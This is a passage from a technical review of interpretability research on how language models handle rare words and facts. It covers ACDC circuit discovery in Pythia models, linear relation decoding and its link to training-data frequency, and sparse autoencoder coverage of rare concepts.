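Rare words were not much harder than common ones for the four larger models, which copied at least 92.9% of the targets correctly in every band. Pythia-70m, the smallest model, copied 30.1% correctly in the rarest band and 67.0% in the most common.

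### Finding a circuit by pruning

To find the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a pruning method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC treats the model as a network of attention heads and MLPs joined by connections, of which Pythia-1.4b has 80,581. It works as follows:

1. Run the full model on ordinary prompts and record its output probabilities.
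2. Run it on corrupted prompts, in which random words from the same band replace the second copy of the prefix, and store the activations.
3. Starting at the output and working backwards, give one connection its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. If this barely increases the KL divergence from the full model, leave the connection ablated for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on to the next connection. Whatever remains at the end is the circuit.

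With $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the current circuit and $e$ for the connection under test, the method removes $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\parallel C\setminus e)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\parallel C)<\tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. The researchers chose one threshold for each model, using only the control condition, and applied it to every band.

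Because ACDC tests connections one at a time, it has to make arbitrary choices. If two connections carry the same information and either would be enough, ACDC can remove the first without harm but then has to keep the second. When two routes are almost equally good, a small difference between sets of prompts can decide which one ACDC keeps. ACDC can also leave out much of a known circuit. In one run on the IOI task, it kept nine heads, all among the 26 that researchers had found by hand, and those nine were sufficient for the task.

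Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, sampling new words and prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy in its own band. Ablating any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

### Signs of a separate circuit for rare words

Circuit size and overlap alone suggest that the circuits specialize by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently bigger than those for common words. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2% of the model's connections, while those for the most common band kept 2.5%. Circuits from different bands also overlapped less than circuits from the same band. The table gives overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.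 The last two columns give accuracy when a circuit from the two rarer bands runs on words from the two more common bands, and the reverse.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
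| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

The differences in overlap are statistically reliable but small. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for the same band differ in most of their connections, and circuits for different bands differ only slightly more.

### Running each circuit on every band

Circuits found on words from one frequency band did only two or three percentage points worse, on average, on words from the others. If rare words had their own mechanism, the drop should have been large. But the loss was greater in one direction. In Pythia-1.4b, common-word circuits scored 71.7% on rare words, while rare-word circuits scored 92.1% on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. That explanation is compatible with a single mechanism,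 but a circuit found on common words can still be a noticeably less complete description of how the model handles rare ones.

The best evidence for a single mechanism is that the circuits share a core of connections. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Connections found in all five did much worse, and in Pythia-1.4b they recovered only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy. We would expect this if the model has several routes for the same information. Each run of ACDC would then keep a different selection of routes, and the few kept in every run would not be enough by themselves.

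In a related test, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions (the core) and added others from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in that band and by 73.3 in the others. The researchers describe the added connections as unique to one band, but the set apparently includes connections that several bands share, because the gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. The transfer to other bands is therefore less surprising. Their separate finding that connections unique to one band add almost no accuracy is more informative.

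The remaining advantage in a circuit's own band was 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that it comes from the ablation method, because it disappeared when they used zero ablation. But with zero ablation, circuits in the three largest models had hardly any accuracy, so any advantage could only have been small. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but not statistically significant. Frequency may therefore still have a small effect on which connections matter.

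Two further checks make a large effect unlikely. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, and this matching was slightly more common for pairs from different bands than for pairs from the same band. The averages therefore don't seem to hide a group of prompts that only their own band's circuit can handle. A second discovery method, which ranks connections by gradients, chose largely different connections and gave an own-band advantage of at most 4.6 points at any circuit size.

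### Swapping internal states

The researchers also tested the models directly, without using the circuits. They took the activations at the last token of a prompt from one band, inserted them at the same layer into a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's target. At the best layer, this worked at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

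The swaps are weaker evidence than the figures suggest. They worked best at the 11th of 12 layers in Pythia-160m and the 23rd of 24 in Pythia-410m, and by that point the model has probably already found the word. The swaps show that the model stores the copied word in the same format whether the word is rare or common, but not that it finds the word in the same way.

The models did settle on a prediction later for rare words than for common ones. When Bayat Makou and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word, the prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% of the way for common ones. The difference was largest in Pythia-1.4b. Baldock and colleagues used late settling as a measure of difficulty in image classifiers, but the larger Pythia models copied rare words almost as accurately as common ones. Bayat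 Makou and colleagues could not identify the cause of the later settling.

### Scoring whole components instead of connections

An attention head can send its output to hundreds of later components. If a circuit includes just one of those connections, researchers can score the circuit by keeping that connection and ablating the others, or by keeping them all because the head is part of the circuit. Most circuit studies keep them all. This restores many connections that the discovery method rejected, so an incomplete circuit can appear to work.

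Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions and found that keeping whole components, rather than only those connections, raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. The 85-point gain is an extreme case because the shared connections in that model were a badly incomplete circuit. The full circuits for Pythia-1.4b already scored about 88% with single connections, so their scores had little room to rise. Still, the example shows that a component-level score can be high even when most of the connections a circuit needs are missing. Such a score would also hide differences between bands, since almost any selection of connections would pass.

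### A case with two real mechanisms

The researchers checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, since otherwise a failure to find them would mean little. They used the six small networks with two rules, in which attention heads copied from the prompt and MLPs recalled memorised pairs. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and were almost perfectly interchangeable. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and when they ran on the other rule, their accuracy on a choice between two answers fell from 99.9% to 57.7%.

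So the tests can detect when two mechanisms are completely separate, but they might miss a partial separation, such as an extra step that the model uses only for some rare words.

### Subject-verb agreement and the limits of the result

The researchers repeated the main tests on a grammatical task. The model has to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The dogs near the tree", where the noun closest to the verb differs in number from the subject. The nouns came from three frequency bands matched for word length. Circuits again differed in their connections but worked across bands. A circuit's advantage on its own band was between 0.2 and 1.9 points, and only the largest advantage, in Pythia-410m, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The connections shared by at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy in all five models.

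Rare nouns did not consistently have larger circuits, though. In four of the five models, transfer was now slightly better from common to rare than from rare to common. The 20-point loss on rare words in Pythia-1.4b therefore seems specific to the copying task, not general to rare inputs.

The copying experiment could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt, so it can't show whether two bands use the same connection at different tokens. The researchers also didn't look at features within a component, so the same head could carry different information for rare and common words. Both tasks are simple, and all the models are small by current standards.

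### How much circuits vary anyway

The differences between bands would have been easy to misread without the repeated runs. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three runs for the same band, but a circuit from one run worked as well on another run's prompts as on its own.

Méloux and colleagues found similar instability with other discovery methods, which estimate the importance of each connection from gradients. They drew 100 new datasets from the same prompts, sampling with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each one. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they also changed how the method combined scores across prompts and what replacement values it used, which gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap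 of 0.086, yet each disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs. They recommend reporting how much a circuit changes when researchers resample the data.

Unstable results don't always mean there are several good explanations. On IOI, circuits for the same Llama model disagreed with it on at least 69% of inputs, so differences between the circuits may be due more to a failed search than to the model.

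Researchers can check every possible circuit in a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for an IOI circuit, then for a second one that avoided the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, but such a flexible search may instead have assembled working circuits that the full model doesn't use in that form. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%,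 even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place, so the two are not simply independent backups.

### Families of IOI prompts

Different connections performed the same function in the copying experiment, but a single component can also perform different functions on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt by following each head's attention to a token back to the earlier signals that caused it. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the repeated name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording instead, such as whether a prompt began with "While" or "Then".

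The same name-mover head is important in both GPT-2 groups, but it receives different signals. When the repeated name comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to that mark. When the repeated name comes second, the right answer is the first item, so this signal would not help, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. This difference may be connected with the higher faithfulness scores Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit when the repeated name came first.

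A language model wrote and scored the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. They also did not test whether a circuit from one group works on the other. But their result shows why Bayat Makou and colleagues limit their conclusion to connections between components. Comparing only which heads each circuit contains would show the same name mover in both groups, but not the difference in what it reads.

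Standard circuit discovery would miss it too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that the usual methods average each connection's importance over all prompts and return one circuit. These methods can't reveal whether the model handles some prompts differently.

### Stability and generalization

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) used differences between circuits to predict where a model would do badly. Sun sorted addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in the first and second numbers, and estimated how much each connection in Gemma-2-2B mattered for each kind. Sun then compared the rankings of connections and found roughly five groups of problems. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't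 change the sum.

Sun therefore expected the model's accuracy to depend on the order of the numbers, and it did. When adding a six-digit number and a two-digit number, Gemma got 70% of problems right if the six-digit number came first and 47% if the two-digit number did. In a second experiment, on an older model called phi-1.5, Sun added brackets to logical expressions whose only operator was "not". The brackets don't affect the answer, but they changed the ranking of connections, and the model's accuracy fell by 40%.

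These are qualitative predictions on a few simple tasks, and a low correlation between two rankings does not by itself show that the model uses two methods. The copying circuits also differed while doing the same job. But the larger models copied about equally accurately in every band, whereas Gemma's accuracy changed along with its circuits, so a real difference in method is more plausible for Gemma. Sun did not test this more directly by running a circuit found with one order of the numbers on problems with the other order.

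## Linear decoding of facts that are seldom mentioned

In the copying experiment, the answer was always in the prompt, and the rarity of the words had little effect on the circuits' behavior. To name a country's capital, a model must use what it learned in training, so how often the fact appeared in the training data could matter much more.

### One map for a whole relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) examines facts that link a subject to an answer, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". By the middle layers, the activations at the last token of "Miles Davis" already contain much information about him. The later layers then pick out the instrument through many non-linear steps. For some relations, however, a single linear map gives nearly the same result as those steps for any subject.

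Let $\mathbf s$ stand for the activations at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $\mathbf o$ for the last layer's activations just before the answer. The map estimates $\mathbf o$ as

$$\hat{\mathbf o}=\beta W\mathbf s+\mathbf b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix, $\mathbf b$ is a constant vector and $\beta$ is a single number. Researchers compute $W$ and $\mathbf b$ from the model itself, using eight subjects and their answers:

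1. Prompt the model with one of the subjects, after showing it the other seven with their answers.
2. Record $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf o$, and compute the Jacobian $J$, a table of how much each number in $\mathbf o$ would change if each number in $\mathbf s$ changed slightly.
3. Do the same for the other seven subjects, then average:

$$W=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}J_i\qquad\qquad \mathbf b=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(\mathbf o_i-J_i\mathbf s_i\right)$$

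This is like approximating a curve by its tangent, which works if the curve is nearly straight over the range that matters. The averaged matrix underestimated how much $\mathbf o$ changes from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by $\beta$. They used 2.25 for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021.

They scored each map on new subjects in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map and the model give the same answer, judged by its first token. Causality is how often the map, run backwards, can change the model's answer as intended. Suppose the model answers "trumpet" for Miles Davis, with final activations $\mathbf o$, and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, with final activations $\mathbf o'$. The map implies that the following change to Davis's activations should turn him into a guitarist:

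$$\Delta\mathbf s=W^{\dagger}(\mathbf o'-\mathbf o)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. The edit succeeds if the model now answers "guitar".

| Relation (GPT-J) | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 65% | 87% |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
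| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. The scores cover only facts that GPT-J predicts correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low ones. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that a model may be unable to encode a relation linearly at a single layer when the relation has very many possible answers, such as people's names. That could explain the result for chief executives but not the result for stars, because the relation for stars has only slightly more possible answers than the one for largest cities.

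### Counting joint mentions

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, proposed that the difference comes from how often the training text mentions a subject together with its answer. They studied GPT-J and the one- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo models because the training text of all three is public. For each of 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same stretch of training text, then averaged the counts. For OLMo, they did this at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training, and fitted new maps at each one.

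Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of joint mentions of the subject and answer, and at about 0.6 to 0.7 with counts of either one alone. It averaged above 90% for relations with more than roughly 1,000 joint mentions in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Smaller models may need more mentions, though three models are too few to establish this.

The thresholds held at every stage of training. The first checkpoint came about 2% of the way through, when a relation with 50,000 joint mentions in the whole training text would already have had about 1,000, if they were evenly spread. The stable thresholds are evidence that the maps improve with exposure to the particular facts, not just because the whole model gets better.

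Some relations below a threshold also had good maps. The paper's abstract acknowledges this, but its conclusion overstates the finding by saying that relations below the threshold will not have good maps.

The relation between a country and its largest city had the best linear map of the five relations that Merullo and colleagues highlighted. The map's causality was above 90%, so a researcher who edited the activations for "Canada" using the difference between the outputs for Turkey and Canada could expect the model to answer "Istanbul" at least nine times out of ten.

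Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Missing knowledge can't explain all of these failures, because each edit involves two stars and the model should be right about both in roughly 71% of random pairs (0.84 × 0.84). The model evidently gets from a star to its constellation in some way that the map doesn't capture.

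### Rare facts within a well-known relation

Because the counts are averages over a relation, they don't show whether the map works for a rare fact in a relation whose facts are mostly common. Suppose 22 countries each have 5,000 joint mentions with their capitals and two others have 50 each. The average is almost 4,600, above all three thresholds. The map could fail for the two countries with 50 mentions and still work for 92% of the countries.

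Merullo and colleagues did examine individual facts, but they used how well the map worked on each fact to estimate how often names appeared in the training text. On relations left out of the fitting, their estimates of how often the answer appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Their estimates of how often the subject and answer appeared together were barely better than guessing the average, partly because most counts were close to the average. Estimates for the same answer could also vary widely with the subject. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

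*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, named both cities correctly. Nine of the countries were in the original dataset, and the researchers added the other 13, which they describe as rarer in text. The map for capitals gave the right answer for seven of the nine original countries but only five of the 13 added ones. The map for largest cities also got seven and five right.

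The mistakes followed patterns. The output was the country's own name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland.

This fits the idea that maps fail on rarer facts even within a well-known relation, and missing knowledge can't be the reason because the model answered every question correctly. But the sample is small, and a gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also give no counts for individual countries. Vietnam and Switzerland are hardly obscure, and each probably appears with its capital far more than 1,000 times in the training text. If so, passing the threshold does not guarantee that the map will reproduce a particular fact. (The thresholds are for causality, which is usually higher than the faithfulness measured here.)

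### Can the model answer at all?

Merullo and colleagues found that causality also rises with the model's accuracy. In the final OLMo-7B, causality and accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average. A poor map for a rare relation may therefore mean only that the model never learned the facts. The two clear exceptions were the relation about stars and the one about which company makes a product. Both are rare, and the model's accuracy on them was much higher than causality.

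Joint mentions were a weaker predictor when Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is how well the maps match the model's own answers, right or wrong. The correlation was 0.46 across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. This isn't an exact replication, because they measured faithfulness instead of causality, counted whole documents and used rank correlation.

They got a better prediction from how strongly the model associates a subject with the answer when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", averaged them over subjects of the same type, and used the result to rank possible next words for each subject. The higher the model's answer to the actual question ranked, the more faithful the relation's map tended to be, with a correlation of 0.74. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

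The prominence of an answer might explain why maps for the same countries can differ so much. In OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness was 88% for capitals but 40% for currencies, and the model ranked currencies much lower when given the neutral prompt. Frequency could still be the underlying cause, since a capital may be prominent because so many texts mention it with its country. Neither study tested this by changing how often a model saw a fact in training.

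Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, separated recall from linearity more thoroughly, in eleven models and 70 relations. For each relation, they measured how often the model picked the right answer and how well a linear probe could read that answer from the subject's activations. They then replaced the answers with arbitrary labels. For example, they used "crab" for Europe, fine-tuned the model to connect Paris with "crab", and tested whether it would also connect Munich with "crab". They never gave the model the mapping from labels to continents.

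Models generalized much better on relations that the probe could read. The correlation across relations was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. It was 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for recall, and 0.70 to 0.82 after also controlling for the numbers of subjects and answers and how often the subjects appeared in text. So a model can recall facts that are hard to read linearly, but how readable they are affects what it can learn from them. However, Mehri and Schütze counted only mentions of the subject, so their results don't show whether rare subject-answer pairs are less linear.

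In the strongest models, missing knowledge may be a less common reason for failure on rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts in the most popular fifth of its test set and 94.5% of those in the least popular fifth. The gap between the two groups was far larger when the model had to recall stored facts without reasoning first. These figures don't show whether the facts can be decoded linearly, but they suggest that for most rare facts, the model has stored knowledge for interpretability research to explain.

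### What a good or bad map shows

A linear map can match the model's answers without capturing the relation. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo 3 7B which university each of 91 people attended, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them. A map that always produced that word would match the model 59% of the time, which is the faithfulness they measured. Two relations about US presidents initially scored 100% because the first token of every year was a blank space, but scored 74% and 79% after a correction.

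Good maps may also be less specific to one relation than they seem. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties, such as the associated country, whether the subject is a city or a dish. Rohweder and colleagues saw a similar overlap when they combined the constant from the map for capitals with the matrix from the map for largest cities. The combined map gave the correct answer for 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original capitals map.

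An inaccurate linear map does not prove that the model stores the facts non-linearly, because the method uses only eight examples and assumes that their average Jacobian works for every other subject. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find with current methods.

Probes trained on more data can find linear structure that the eight-example Jacobian maps miss. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found such structure with probes trained to reproduce a model's probabilities for a few possible answers. They tested properties of sentences, such as tense, in two models, with two and eight billion parameters. The results varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question, and none of the tests concerned rare facts.

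*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) applied trained probes to facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. The probes were trained on 80% of the subjects in each category and tested on the rest. The answers were linearly readable in all five models tested, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. On a separate set of facts that the models could recall, probes for three of the models ranked the first token of the correct answer above every other token in the vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time.

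The study left the effects of frequency to future work. Rare facts might need a different kind of explanation, or a linear explanation might work but take more than eight examples to find.

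## Sparse autoencoder features for rare concepts

Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation before fitting a linear map to it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns whatever features best reconstruct a model's activations. A concept that seldom comes up has little effect on the reconstruction, so it may get no feature at all. Researchers usually name a feature after the text on which it fires most strongly, and the name may not fit the other text that activates it.

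### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns a model's activations $\mathbf x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f_i$, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds $\mathbf x$ by adding up one direction $\mathbf d_i$ per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation:

$$f_i(\mathbf x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf x+b_i)\qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=\mathbf b+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i$$

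ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature stays off unless the activations lie far enough along its encoder direction $\mathbf w_i$. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs to minimize the average of this loss over many tokens:

$$\mathcal L(\mathbf x)=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\lVert\mathbf d_i\rVert$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes active features, which pushes the SAE to use only a few on each token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

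Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Why an average loss favours common concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. Suppose concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of the activations, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when the SAE devotes $n_i$ features to it. Under some simplifying assumptions, the average loss is

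$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

In the simplest case, a concept is either present or absent and needs one feature. Each appearance adds 1 to the loss without the feature and $\lambda$ with it, so a feature for a concept with frequency $p_i$ reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. An SAE with $N$ features therefore has the lowest loss when they cover the $N$ most common concepts. A feature for a concept found on one token in a thousand reduces the loss 10,000 times as much as a feature for one found on one token in ten million, even if the SAE reconstructs both concepts equally badly without those features.

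The bias may be stronger than this. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data whose known concepts were divided into groups of equal size. The number of features a group received grew roughly with its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many.

Common concepts with several dimensions could also crowd out rare ones. If a concept's activations form a circle, for example, an SAE can keep lowering its loss by assigning more features to the circle, each covering a smaller arc. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common concept of this kind took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. They could not establish whether this happens in real models. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features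 soon stopped helping, so the problem may be mild.

### London boroughs and the frequency threshold

To see which concepts had their own features, Templeton and colleagues used a three-step test:

1. Give the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and note the five most active features on the last token.
2. Have Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each of these features fires on.
3. Have a person judge whether any description specifically picks out the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists in general would not count.

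Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the test misses any feature outside the top five.

They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had a feature, while those it seldom mentioned did not. In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features:

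$$p_{50\%}\approx\frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

A live feature is one that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Share that never fired | Live features | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

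A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times too rare for the largest SAE. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including one for that concept. If only 35% of its features were live, as in the largest SAE, it would need almost 2.9 billion in total. It would also need far more training text. If an SAE had to see a concept 1,000 times to learn it (an invented figure), the text would have to contain a trillion tokens.

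This extrapolates far from three SAEs and from concepts with one-word names. The count of live features also becomes unreliable for concepts this rare. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens has about a 99% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so researchers would count it as dead.

### When a concept has no feature of its own

A model's activations can contain information about a concept even if the SAE has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The information could also lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which may be up to 35% of the variance. A probe trained on labelled examples of the concept could use either source.

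Work on image models supports the idea that a single concept can be spread across several features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared SAE features with human labels for attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and for objects in everyday scenes. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than the best single feature did. But the groups still matched much less closely than linear probes trained on the same image representations, so the SAEs had recovered only part of the available information.

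Larger dictionaries did not reliably help. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. With one common type of SAE trained on the bird images, larger dictionaries generally matched the labels better, but beyond a small size their features responded much less reliably to the edits. Some features that seemed to match an attribute were probably responding to something correlated with it, such as another trait of the same species. The main scores average over all attributes, so they don't show whether rare attributes scored lower.

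### Specialized autoencoders

Instead of making the dictionary larger, researchers can make the rare concepts more common in the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered because of the text that trained the language model or the text that trained the SAE, since the two were very similar. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's text. For physics, they proceeded as follows:

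1. Take a small sample of text from the field, here about 9,200 tokens from physics papers.
2. Search a large collection of web text for similar documents, which gave 13.9 million tokens. Searching by meaning worked better than searching for shared words.
3. Fine-tune an existing general SAE on the documents found.

The threshold above suggests why this could work. The SAE in this experiment, for the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2b, had 16,384 features. Suppose a physics term appears once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of physics text. The term would be far too rare in the web text to get a feature in an SAE of this size, but common enough in the physics text.

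To measure coverage, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens whose probability each feature raises most, and counted a token as covered if it appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered a significantly higher proportion of the rare tokens in physics papers than the same SAE fine-tuned on general web text. This evidence is indirect because a feature can raise the probability of a rare token without firing reliably on the concept.

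They also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimizes the average of the losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$ in a batch, while a tilted loss gives extra weight to the largest ones:

$$\tilde L(t)=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to 0, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss. For four tokens with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 at $t=1$ and 4.9 at $t=10$. When $t$ is large, the SAE can lower its loss substantially only by improving on the worst token.

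In a test on a tiny language model, tilting reduced errors on rare tokens and raised the average error slightly. In the physics experiment, rare tokens made up a larger share of the covered tokens as the tilt increased. However, the researchers scaled each SAE's total coverage to 1 for this comparison, so the share would also rise if an SAE merely covered fewer common tokens. Tilting produced features that fire on a wider range of text. Muhamed and colleagues consider such features useful for detecting rare concepts but less useful for precise control.

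Their best-known result comes from a specialized SAE without the tilted loss. They trained a classifier on a small Pythia model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then ablated the SAE features most responsible for this and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

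| Source of the ablated features | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 61.9% | 24.4% | Not reported |
| General SAE | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized SAE | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General SAE, cut to one-eighth size | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized SAE, cut to one-eighth size | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

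The specialized SAE raised accuracy on the worst group by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier after the ablation reduced the advantage to half a point. The reduced SAEs provide stronger evidence for specialization. Cutting the general SAE to an eighth of its size removed features that the task needed. Specialized training made up for most of that loss, and its advantage was still 31 points after retraining.

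Gender is not a rare concept in biographies, so this experiment shows better control over a classifier, not better detection of rare concepts. The researchers also used labelled data from the balanced set to choose which features to ablate. A specialized SAE helps only if someone knows in advance which field to collect text from.

### Names taken from the strongest activations

The Golden Gate Bridge feature suggests that a name can fit a feature's strong activations but not many of its weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues found that the weaker activations, unlike the strong ones, also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, estimates from their graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. By the same graph, the text at a typical activation is unrelated to the bridge.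 Both readings of the graph were made by eye, but the feature is one of the clearest examples in Templeton and colleagues' paper.

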